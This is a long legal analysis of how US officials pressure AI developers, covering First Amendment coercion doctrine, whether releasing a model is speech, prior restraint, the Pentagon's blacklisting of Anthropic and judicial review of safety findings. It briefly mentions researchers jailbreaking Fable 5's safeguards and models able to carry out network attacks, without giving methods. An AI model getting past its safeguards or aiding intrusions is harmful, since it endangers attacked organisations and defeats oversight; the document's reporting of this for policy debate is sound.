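The official need not spell out the adverse consequences, and offering a favour counts as much as threatening a punishment. Sotomayor wrote that the Constitution draws no distinction between threatening to prosecute and saying "comply and I'll look the other way". Some of the insurance policies did break New York law, and Vullo was free to enforce that law, but not to use it to suppress the NRA's advocacy.

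Lakier reads the decision as a categorical ban on using threats or inducements to suppress speech, even if they are weak or unsuccessful. If she is right, *R.C. Maxwell* and *Penthouse* have little authority left. But the Court did not expressly reject such cases, and Sotomayor wrote as though she were restating settled law. Lakier concedes that lower courts could confine the decision to its facts. A trial judge in Washington might still follow *Penthouse* where an official had no enforcement power and did not allude to anyone else's.

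### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

Two lawsuits over tools for tracking immigration officers may show how much courts still disagree. In the first, Kassandra Rosado ran a Facebook group for reporting sightings around Chicago, and Kreisau Group made Eyes Up, an app for saving videos of the officers. Facebook disabled the group and Apple removed the app. Judge Jorge Alonso, in Chicago, granted a preliminary injunction on April 17, 2026. His opinion, excerpted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), relied on *Backpage*. He wrote that Attorney General Pam Bondi and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had demanded the removals "rather than requested" them, and had suggested that the companies might face prosecution.

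*Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Alonso, 2026) barred the defendants from any action, "formal or informal", to pressure Facebook into suppressing the group. The preliminary injunction means only that Alonso thought the plaintiffs were likely to win. On August 4, he refused to dismiss the case, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi*.

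The second lawsuit concerns ICEBlock, a better-known app that Apple also removed. Bondi said publicly that she had contacted Apple "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app" and that Apple had done so. The app's creator, Joshua Aaron, sued in Washington in December 2025. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*, the government argues that no official said anything a reasonable person would take as a threat, and that Apple may have acted for its own reasons. The docket showed no ruling on the government's motion to dismiss by mid-November 2026. The judge must apply D.C. Circuit law, so her decision could show how much of *Penthouse* is still good law.

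The D.C. Circuit has been more receptive to a related claim, that the government retaliated against someone for speech already published. Media Matters, a media watchdog, had reported that major brands' ads appeared beside pro-Nazi posts on X. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent it a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. The FTC wanted, among much else, the group's studies of online advertising and the "data sets and code" needed to replicate them (D.C. Circuit, 2025).

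That August, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand, and in October the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to leave her injunction in place during the appeal. The majority observed that the FTC had not said what law Media Matters might have broken, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025). The dissenting judge, Justin Walker, called the evidence of retaliation "sparse", as Today's General Counsel's *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight* reports. The FTC withdrew the demand in April 2026 and the parties ended the case in May, so the appeals court never issued a final ruling. The October decision is less useful as a precedent because the majority also stressed the case's "unique and (thus far) undisputed facts", as quoted in MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters*.

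The Supreme Court strengthened this kind of claim in spring 2026, in a case about an anti-abortion pregnancy centre. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group, the Court unanimously recognised that a subpoena can itself cause First Amendment harm. A developer could try a retaliation claim if an investigation followed its public criticism of the government. The claim would be harder to make if the investigation followed a refusal to delay a launch, because the developer would first have to show that the First Amendment protected its refusal.

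Courts also disagree about how much weight to give an official's position. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit found that even polite requests from the FBI to social media companies were coercive, because of the agency's inherent authority. The Supreme Court threw that case out in *Murthy v. Missouri* because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the requests were coercive. The Ninth Circuit, also in 2023, thought it unreasonable for Amazon to feel coerced by a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren, because one senator has so little power alone. Lakier thinks both courts gave too much weight to the official's position and should have looked at what the official said and could realistically have done.

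The law on threats of bad publicity is also unsettled. The D.C. Circuit thinks officials must be free to condemn companies, while the Seventh Circuit mentioned Dart's press conference but rested its decision on the hint of prosecution. Lakier would let officials criticise a company as harshly as they like, but not offer to stay silent if it complies. On that view, David Sacks was entitled to accuse Anthropic publicly of neglecting safety, but would not have been entitled to offer privately to hold back the accusation if Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

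### Why so few companies sue

Lakier doubts that even a strong rule will stop much jawboning, mainly because outsiders rarely see it. Agencies must publish their regulations and usually invite comments on them first, but nobody has to disclose a phone call, and the companies that receive the calls have good reasons to keep quiet. In 1971 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) warned radio stations about songs that glorified drugs, and its staff later circulated a list of 22 titles. Stations across the country dropped them at once. They had little to lose by dropping a few songs, whereas losing a licence could have put a station out of business.

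Steel companies behaved differently in the 1960s. President Kennedy pressed them to keep prices down, but they raised prices again within a year because obeying him was expensive. A frontier developer falls between the radio stations and the steel companies. Holding back its best model costs it far more than dropping a few songs costs a radio station, so it has more reason to resist. But it also depends on the government's goodwill, which makes a lawsuit unattractive.

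Even when somebody sues, it is hard to show that government pressure caused a company's decision. Officials tend to pressure companies when the public is already angry, so the company may have been responding to its customers instead. The Supreme Court eased this problem in *Vullo* by treating the recipient's reaction as evidence of coercion rather than a requirement for proving it. But a plaintiff still needs to know what the official said. In *Censorship-by-Proxy*, Sperry (2026) puts more of the blame on the wide discretion Congress has given agencies such as the FTC and FCC, because an official with many ways to hurt a company can usually pressure it without naming one.

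In all the successful coercion cases above, the plaintiff was someone the pressured company had dropped. In *Bantam Books*, the publishers sued, not the distributor, and neither Visa nor Facebook sued an official. OpenAI, by contrast, was under pressure from officials to limit its own product. If it preferred to avoid a conflict with them, no obvious outsider had the same stake in the launch to sue in its place.

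### Applying the factors to GPT-5.6

If OpenAI had sued over the White House request to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, its case would have been weak on wording. Nobody has published what the two White House offices said, and press reports describe a request. Sam Altman's memo about customer-by-customer approval sounds like more than a suggestion, but it is in his words rather than an official's.

The evidence on authority is mixed. Neither office can license or ban a model, but the Commerce Department can restrict exports, and its secretary was talking to Altman about the model. A judge who followed *Backpage* would probably take Commerce's power into account, but one who followed *Penthouse* might consider only the powers of the two offices that made the request.

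OpenAI's reaction is consistent with having felt threatened. It gave the government customers' names and objected to making the process permanent. But it also gave safety reasons for a phased release, and it has not said publicly that anyone threatened it. A court would in any case ask how a reasonable company would have understood the request. By June 24, such a company would have known that a letter from Commerce had made Fable 5 unavailable twelve days earlier.

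No published account describes an official mentioning a penalty, so the last factor favours the government. The White House said in July that launch decisions belonged to the companies, but that statement came too late to show what OpenAI understood in June.

OpenAI would probably lose on these facts, because its claim would depend almost entirely on treating the Fable 5 shutdown as an unspoken threat. *Vullo* allows a judge to consider that background, and a sympathetic judge might let the case go far enough for OpenAI to obtain the officials' messages. But if the shutdown alone were enough, nearly any request the administration made to an AI developer that month would have been coercive. That reasoning is close to the Fifth Circuit's mistake about the FBI.

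Suppose the official had added, "If you launch more widely, Commerce will have to consider export controls, as it did with Fable 5." His wording would then set a condition instead of making an appeal. His own lack of authority would matter much less, because he would have invoked a department that has it, much as Dart invoked federal prosecutors. The threat would also be more believable than Dart's, because Commerce had just used that power. OpenAI could point to a specific statement to explain why it felt threatened, and the official would have named the adverse consequence himself. OpenAI would have a strong argument under *Vullo* and a respectable one even under *Penthouse*.

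Mentioning export controls would not be enough to show coercion. For example, the official might have said that Commerce was already reviewing the model under its export rules and that OpenAI's launch plans would not affect the outcome. OpenAI might find this alarming, but the official would not be using the review as leverage, because OpenAI could not avoid it by giving in.

The added sentence would not settle whether the official made the threat in order to punish or suppress speech, which the *Vullo* test also requires. The government would say it wanted to prevent cyberattacks. Rhode Island's commission also had a protective aim, and the Supreme Court gave that aim no weight. But the commission objected to what the books said, whereas officials were worried about what GPT-5.6 could do. A court could treat that difference as decisive or irrelevant, depending on whether it saw releasing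 a model as speech.

### When a warning is true

The government's best reply is that a true warning about a real danger is advice. If testers find that a model can break into company networks, officials ought to tell the developer, and it would be perverse to make the warning illegal because the danger is serious. Lakier accepts much of this. She thinks warnings from national security experts can help companies make better decisions, and she rejects the Fifth Circuit's view that health officials broke the rule just by giving advice that platforms then followed. She cites the law professor Ashutosh Bhagwat, who pointed out that under the Fifth Circuit's approach, the FBI would break the rule if it urged a platform to close an account run by the Islamic State and the platform did so.

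If an official presents a safety finding by describing the test results, explaining the risk and recommending a delay, the developer has reasons it can check. It may then wait because it fears causing an attack or being blamed for one, without having been coerced.

The defence that a concern is real works less well once the official adds a penalty. The insurers in *Vullo* really had broken the law, and some of the books in *Bantam Books* may really have been obscene, but neither fact excused the threats. American labour law helps to show why. Under *NLRB v. Gissel Packing* (1969), an employer may predict the effects of unionising if they are outside its control and it has objective grounds, but it may not threaten effects that it would bring about itself. Officials don't control whether strangers carry out a cyberattack, but the government does choose whether to issue an export order, so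 a statement that one will follow a launch can be accurate and still be a threat. Nor does a warning about hackers explain why officials should clear customers one at a time.

The hardest case is an official who sincerely believes that a wide launch would justify a lawful export order, and says so. He could argue that *Vullo* bars officials only from doing indirectly what they may not do directly, and that Commerce could have issued this order directly. He would also be giving the company useful notice. The argument is serious, and its strength depends on whether the order would have been lawful. The developer could answer with *Bantam Books*, where Rhode Island could lawfully have prosecuted the sale of obscene books, but a state commission used the prospect of prosecution to avoid proving its case. An official who relies on the prospect of an export order does the same, because the developer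 gives way before anyone has to state the order's legal basis or defend it to a judge.

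## Whether releasing a model is protected speech

The First Amendment rule against coercion covers only speech. If an official uses threats to make a carmaker hold back a new engine, the carmaker may have a claim under some other law, but not under *Bantam Books* or *Vullo*. An AI developer relying on those cases therefore has to identify something expressive that officials suppressed. It could point to the model itself, the text the model produces, the model's design choices, or the company's own public statements. Courts have ruled on some of these questions, mostly in cases about older technology.

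### The model as code

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, because export law then classed strong encryption as a munition. He sued, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that programmers use source code, which people write and read, to exchange ideas, as mathematicians use equations. She did not extend the ruling to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case with more judges. That withdrew the panel's decision, so *Bernstein* binds no court, though people still quote it. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing took place.

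*Junger v. Daley* (2000) binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code as "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer programming". But it added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

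Frontier models fit these cases badly. A model consists mainly of its weights, which are billions of numbers produced by training. Nobody writes them by hand or reads them to learn an idea, so they look more like object code. A developer that publishes its weights for researchers to study and modify can still argue that it is sharing knowledge. In June, OpenAI and Anthropic instead had customers send requests to a remote server, which returned answers but not the model itself.

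### What the model writes

Those customers were paying largely for words, so the model's output is a more natural candidate for protection. The best-known case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, in Florida, refused to dismiss the case on the company's argument that the First Amendment protected what the chatbots wrote. She was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech at that stage, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. She did let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision. *Garcia* therefore leaves the question open, although people sometimes cite it as a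 ruling that chatbots have no protection.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group that filed a brief in *Garcia*, thinks that AI is a medium like any other and that its engineers and users practise a craft as writers do. FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* gives the example of Missouri's attorney general, who threatened in July 2025 to investigate OpenAI because ChatGPT had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. If AI output had no protection, officials could dictate answers like that one.

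The example is persuasive for political answers, but less so for a working attack on a web browser. Nobody has suggested that officials wanted to delay GPT-5.6 because of an opinion it might express. OpenAI could reply that the delay held back everything the model would have produced, including essays and legal advice as well as exploits, and that a government may not close a printing press because one of its books is dangerous. That argument has some force, but it works only if a court first accepts that the model's output is speech.

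### How the developer designed it

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media companies could remove or demote posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a company makes expressive choices when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards, as a newspaper editor does. The Court sent both cases back without a final ruling. Kagan's opinion did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and ignore any standards of the company's own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company expresses anything when it lets a language model decide what is hateful.

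In *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026), which supports Anthropic against the Pentagon, FIRE and four other groups apply *Moody* to Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to revise its answers against a written set of principles, and the groups call these principles "human editorial directions", a phrase from a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision. They conclude that the government cannot make a developer remove safeguards, just as it cannot tell a newspaper what to print. They also cite a March 2026 decision in which a California trial judge applied First Amendment scrutiny to the claims of another AI company, xAI.

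This argument is stronger against a demand to change a model than against a request to delay one. An official who insists on more patriotic answers, for example, is trying to change what the model expresses. In June the government reportedly asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5's safeguards or withdraw the model. That request involved a design choice, since safeguards determine what the model refuses, but officials wanted it to refuse more hacking requests and showed no interest in its values. The request to OpenAI concerned only who could use GPT-5.6 and when.

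### Restricting what a model can do

The government can respond to all of these arguments by saying that it was regulating a tool. Officials who worry that a model can break into company networks would worry just as much if it did so without showing the user a word. On this view, releasing the model is conduct, like selling lock-picks. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), when it let New York officials close a bookshop that customers used for prostitution. The First Amendment did not apply because the officials were enforcing a health law against the prostitution and did not object to the books. A court that followed *Arcara* would reject a coercion claim at the outset and ask only whether the government had a rational basis, which almost any plausible safety concern would provide.

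A less extreme version of the argument is that a model is partly speech, but the restriction targets what the model does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the law targeted the unlocking. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to such restrictions. The government must have an important aim unrelated to suppressing ideas and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court used this test in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). It assumed that the First Amendment applied to a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the US market, then upheld the law because of the data China might collect.

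FIRE et al. argue for strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that it has a compelling aim and has chosen the least restrictive way to achieve it. They say there is no exception for national security, and cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The case is awkward for them because, although the Supreme Court demanded more than intermediate scrutiny, the government still won and kept its ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways to settle disputes.

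Courts seem most likely to apply intermediate scrutiny to a delay that officials base on hacking tests. Preventing cyberattacks is plainly an important aim, so the dispute would be over how much the government restricted. OpenAI could argue that officials held back the whole model when it could have launched with cyber requests blocked. Officials could answer that someone would get past the block, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. Customer-by-customer approval would be harder to defend, because it lets officials choose who may use the model, and nobody has published the criteria.

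A court could also check whether officials restricted a model because of its capability. Anthropic said in June that several rival models that were still on sale had found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. If the government restricts one model and leaves an equally capable one alone, its explanation becomes less believable, though it may have tested the restricted model first.

### Prior restraint and a compulsory 30-day review

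A government bar on speech before publication is a prior restraint, and courts presume it unconstitutional. The Supreme Court applied that presumption in 1971 when it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Courts may be more willing to block the publication of technical secrets. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after others had published similar material, so no appeals court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

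Licensing schemes are prior restraints too, but the Supreme Court allows some of them if they include safeguards. It set these out in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland made cinemas submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one in Baltimore without submitting it, and the state prosecuted him while conceding that the board would have approved it. The Court threw out his conviction because a cinema that disagreed with the board had to sue, with no assurance of a prompt decision. Under *Freedman*:

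- the censor must approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed time
- the court must decide promptly
- the censor must prove that the law allows it to ban the film

Fletcher found in *Bernstein* that encryption licensing failed this test. Officials had 90 days to decide, but the deadline no longer applied if they referred an application to the president, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

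If Congress made the 30-day review in Executive Order 14409 compulsory, a court might accept that length for something as complicated as a frontier model. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Supreme Court gave customs officers 14 days to start a case over imported pictures and 60 days to finish it, though in 1968 it had struck down a Chicago film ordinance under which the administrative stage alone took at least 50 days. But the 30 days cover only the time before trusted partners get the model, so the restraint on the public launch would have no fixed end.

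The order contains none of the other safeguards. It does not require the government to go to court or prove anything, and it sets no standard for passing, so a judge would have nothing to measure a refusal against. If releasing a model is speech and *Freedman* applies, a compulsory version of the present scheme would fail.

*Freedman* might not apply. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city requiring permits for large gatherings in its parks did not need all of *Freedman*'s safeguards, because officials did not consider the message. Officials only had to follow clear standards, decide within 28 days, explain any refusal and face review in court. A court would use this more lenient test if it found that capability testing was also unrelated to the ideas expressed. The present scheme would still fail because it lacks standards, but Congress could fix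 it by publishing the capability thresholds, requiring written reasons, allowing an appeal and capping the total delay. Congress could also create a simple waiting period, after which the developer could launch regardless of what the testers found. That would be even easier to defend, because no official could refuse permission.

An informal request like the one to OpenAI has none of these safeguards. In *Bantam Books*, Justice Brennan treated the commission's notices as a system of prior restraint and treated its lack of procedure as a defect. If a release is speech and an official coerced the delay, the informality of the request weakens the government's position.

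### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

A developer's public statements, such as an essay about AI risk or a press release criticising an official, are ordinary political speech, so the debate about function does not apply to them. But a developer that relies on them must show that officials acted because of what it said. Anthropic made that claim in 2026 over its contracts with the Pentagon, and courts disagreed about it.

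Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It said that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with surveillance.

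On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on the 26th. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced on X that no military contractor could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal designation followed on March 3, based on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who complained, among other things, of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

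Anthropic filed cases in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In San Francisco, it challenged the public announcements and a designation under a 2010 defence procurement law. In the D.C. Circuit, it challenged a parallel designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

#### The rulings in California

Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26. In her opinion, reposted on LessWrong as *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*, she called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Government lawyers also retreated from Hegseth's announcement by conceding that contractors could keep using Claude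 for work unconnected with the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. To prove retaliation, a plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can defeat the claim by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Its lawyers said the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly. Lin did not believe them. The restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and gave Anthropic a security clearance. Nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The morning after the designation,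 Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

She also found that the Pentagon had given Anthropic no notice or chance to respond, although the company could easily have corrected the misunderstanding behind the memo by explaining that it can't reach or alter a model after the Pentagon deploys it. She read the procurement law as covering covert sabotage by an adversary, not an open disagreement over contract terms. And she found that Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings was a final agency action, even though he had announced it in a social media post, because he stated a settled position and demanded immediate compliance.

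The ruling would help a developer that criticised the government and then lost access to a market. It confirms that a company's arguments during a contract dispute can be protected speech, and that officials can't avoid review by using an informal medium. If Anthropic could show that Commerce sent the June 12 letter because of Amodei's public statements, it would have a similar claim.

But Lin did not decide whether Claude or its safeguards are speech, and she expressly declined to rule on Anthropic's theories of content and viewpoint discrimination. Her reasoning offers little help to a developer that refuses to delay a launch but says nothing in public. A safety finding would also give the government the independent motive it lacked in this case. Lin described the risk of sabotage as hypothetical, whereas Amazon's researchers had a real, though minor, jailbreak.

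Simona Grossi, a law professor who filed a brief in the case, would make such motives easier to challenge. In *Expressive Governance Is a First Amendment Threat Hiding in Plain Sight*, Grossi (2026) proposes that officials should have to prove a legitimate reason for their actions once a plaintiff who depends on the government for a contract or licence shows suspicious timing or targeting. Officials acting against an AI provider would need concrete, individual reasons, because so many people now get information through its models. A documented test result might well meet this standard, though a phone call without one would not.

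Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute had filed a brief for the government in Washington. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he criticises the ruling, arguing that Lin underestimated the uncertainty the military faces when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. This concern is about a customer's dependence on a product and has little bearing on a public release. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

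#### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start, and on April 8 it refused to suspend the second designation. The judges attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal, according to the text of their order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), whereas Lin attributed it to the company's public statements. The D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's access to AI during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

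At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The two formed the majority that ruled for the Pentagon on September 25. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued presence in its systems as a national security risk under the 2018 law. He also found that Hegseth had not overstepped the Constitution.

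Both designations rested on much the same facts but different statutes, so the Pentagon could lose one and keep the other. Neither court has to follow the other on the constitutional questions. The Washington decision is more worrying for a developer resisting pressure over a release, because the developer would probably sue there. Every large language model is unpredictable and hard to inspect. If judges accept those traits as support for a security judgment, they will probably accept a test showing that a model can break into networks. However, Katsas and Rao upheld a limit on what the Pentagon and its contractors could use. They did not hold that the government may stop a company from selling a model to everyone else, which is a much greater power than a customer's right to choose its suppliers.

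On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Frazier objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

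The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He noted that the full court had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing would normally cancel the panel's judgment, but the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude under the 2018 law unless the judges also suspended the designation.

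## Whether a court can review a safety finding under the Administrative Procedure Act

A developer that sues under the APA can argue that the government lacked legal authority, skipped a required procedure or had no good reason for what it did. It doesn't have to show that a model is speech or that an official made a threat. Before a judge will consider these arguments, the developer must show that the defendant is an agency, that the agency took what the Act calls "agency action", and that the action was final. The developer must also have no other adequate remedy in court.

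### Whether ONCD and OSTP are agencies

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which is plainly an agency, so a developer could sue the department over CAISI's work. The request to limit GPT-5.6 came from ONCD and OSTP, which are part of the Executive Office of the President, and whether they count as agencies is harder to settle.

The APA defines an agency as "each authority of the Government of the United States", then excludes Congress, the courts and a few other bodies, but it doesn't mention the president. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the president is not an agency because Congress had not clearly said he was one. Massachusetts had lost a seat in the House of Representatives after the 1990 census and objected to how officials had counted federal employees overseas. By law, the Commerce Secretary reports each state's population to the president,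 who then tells Congress how many seats each state gets. The Court ruled that the Secretary's report was not final because it did not bind the president, and that the state could not use the APA to challenge what the president did with it.

If a White House adviser tells the president that a model is dangerous and the president personally calls the developer, the APA covers neither the advice nor the call. The developer could still bring a constitutional claim.

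To decide whether a unit of the president's staff is an agency under the APA, courts in Washington use a test from *Soucie v. David* (1971), a dispute over access to an Office of Science and Technology report on a supersonic airliner. The office was OSTP's predecessor. As quoted in Environmental Law Reporter (1971), the D.C. Circuit read the APA as covering any unit with "substantial independent authority in the exercise of specific functions". A unit that only advised and assisted the president would not qualify. The office qualified because it also evaluated federal research programmes, a job it had taken over from the National Science Foundation. According to a Justice Department legal opinion, Congress drew on *Soucie* when it rewrote the Freedom of Information Act's definition of an agency in 1974.

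OSTP therefore has a fair chance of counting as an agency. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 1976 statute creating OSTP makes advice the director's "primary function", which leaves room for other functions. OSTP also answers requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and in 2016 the D.C. Circuit applied that law to it in a case about its director's private email account. But FOIA expressly covers parts of the Executive Office, unlike the APA's general definition of an agency, so a judge could order OSTP to hand over documents and still hold that the APA doesn't cover its dealings with OpenAI.

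ONCD's case looks weaker. Congress created it in 2021, mainly to advise the president on cybersecurity. It also reviews other agencies' cyber budgets and coordinates how they carry out national strategy. Those powers go beyond advice, but they apply to government departments, not private companies. Executive Order 14409 adds little to the case because it gives the National Cyber Director only a consulting role in classifying models.

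If ONCD and OSTP clearly have no authority over a launch, the government can more easily argue that they are presidential staff, whose requests the APA doesn't cover. A developer would have a stronger case against a department that could act on the request, if the developer could show that the department had made a decision.

### What makes agency action final

The APA defines agency action as a rule, order, licence, sanction or form of relief, the denial of one, or a failure to act. A "rule" can be a statement about a single company, but it must implement, interpret or prescribe law or policy. A report that a model completed a 32-step attack does none of these. Even a statement about the law may not count if it only repeats the agency's earlier position. The D.C. Circuit refused to review an EPA letter about engine labels for that reason, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary,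 *Independent Equip. Dealers Ass'n v. EPA* (2004).

Under the U.S. Supreme Court's 1997 decision in *Bennett v. Spear*, an agency action must meet two conditions to be final. It must complete the agency's decision-making, rather than be tentative or an intermediate step. It must also determine "rights or obligations" or have "legal consequences". Hickman (2023) writes that the Court purported to summarise existing law. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the older cases had looked for an immediate, practical effect on a company's daily business. A developer that has lost two weeks of sales could show that effect quite easily, but legal consequences would be harder to show.

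The facts of *Bennett* are more encouraging for developers than the test. The Fish and Wildlife Service had sent the Bureau of Reclamation an opinion on how the bureau's use of reservoir water would affect endangered fish. The bureau could technically reject the opinion. But the opinion gave it legal permission to harm some of the fish if it met certain conditions, and officials who ignored those conditions risked fines and prison. The Court held that the opinion was final agency action. People harmed by an agency's expert assessment can therefore challenge it in some cases, even if it was addressed to another agency.

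### Reports and advice that courts refused to review

The nearest precedent for a published model evaluation is the D.C. Circuit's *Industrial Safety Equipment Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1988). In 1986 the EPA and a federal research institute published a guide to respirators for workers exposed to asbestos. Regulations allowed 13 types. The guide recommended the two most protective and advised against the other 11, while repeating that all 13 were legal. Manufacturers complained that the agencies had in effect withdrawn approval from most of the market.

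The court disagreed because the guide changed no law and left every certificate valid, and any lost sales would come from customers' choices. But the judges did not accept the EPA's argument that courts can review only legally binding publications. They thought an agency that used publicity to punish a company, especially false or unauthorised publicity, might have imposed a "sanction", which is a form of agency action. The manufacturers had not shown that the guide was false or that anyone meant to punish them.

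Tobacco companies came closer to winning when they challenged a 1993 EPA report that classified second-hand smoke as a known human carcinogen and attributed about 3,000 lung-cancer deaths a year to it. In 1998 a trial judge in North Carolina found that the EPA had broken the law by leaving the industry off an advisory committee, and he struck down the report's first six chapters. In *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative Stabilization Corporation v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2002), the Fourth Circuit threw out his judgment because the report was not final agency action.

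Everyone agreed that the EPA had finished its work, so the court had to decide whether the report had legal consequences. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property and purchasing, had already relied partly on the report to ban smoking in its vehicles. But the Fourth Circuit said the GSA had been "free to embrace or disregard" the report. The judges added that if pressure on third parties were enough to allow review, a company could sue over almost anything the government published. Congress had also forbidden the EPA to regulate under the research statute that authorised the report.

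The Washington Legal Foundation's *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative Stabilization Corp. v. EPA* objects to this result. The foundation, which had filed a brief for the companies, argued that a business should be able to contest an official finding that its product causes cancer, because such a finding can severely damage the business. AI developers could say the same about a finding that their model is a hacking tool. The objection has some force, because the ruling left the companies unable to enforce a procedure that Congress had required. But if economic harm were enough to allow review, companies could tie up unwelcome research in court for years.

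In *Joshi v. National Transportation Safety Board* (2015), the D.C. Circuit refused to review the board's finding that a pilot was the most likely cause of a crash. Joshi's daughter Georgina was flying a small plane that crashed in Indiana in 2006, killing her and four passengers. He hired engineers, who blamed a second aircraft, but the board rejected their analysis. The court held that it could not review the finding or the rejection, because the damage to reputation and finances that he described was a "practical" consequence and review requires a legal one.

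Like CAISI, the safety board investigates and recommends but cannot regulate. But Congress has barred the use of the board's accident reports in civil lawsuits, and no such rule covers CAISI's reports. If hackers used a model that CAISI had criticised, their victims could try to cite the report against the developer. That would probably still not make the report final. The tobacco companies also feared lawsuits, and the Fourth Circuit answered that no statute imposed penalties for ignoring the EPA's conclusions.

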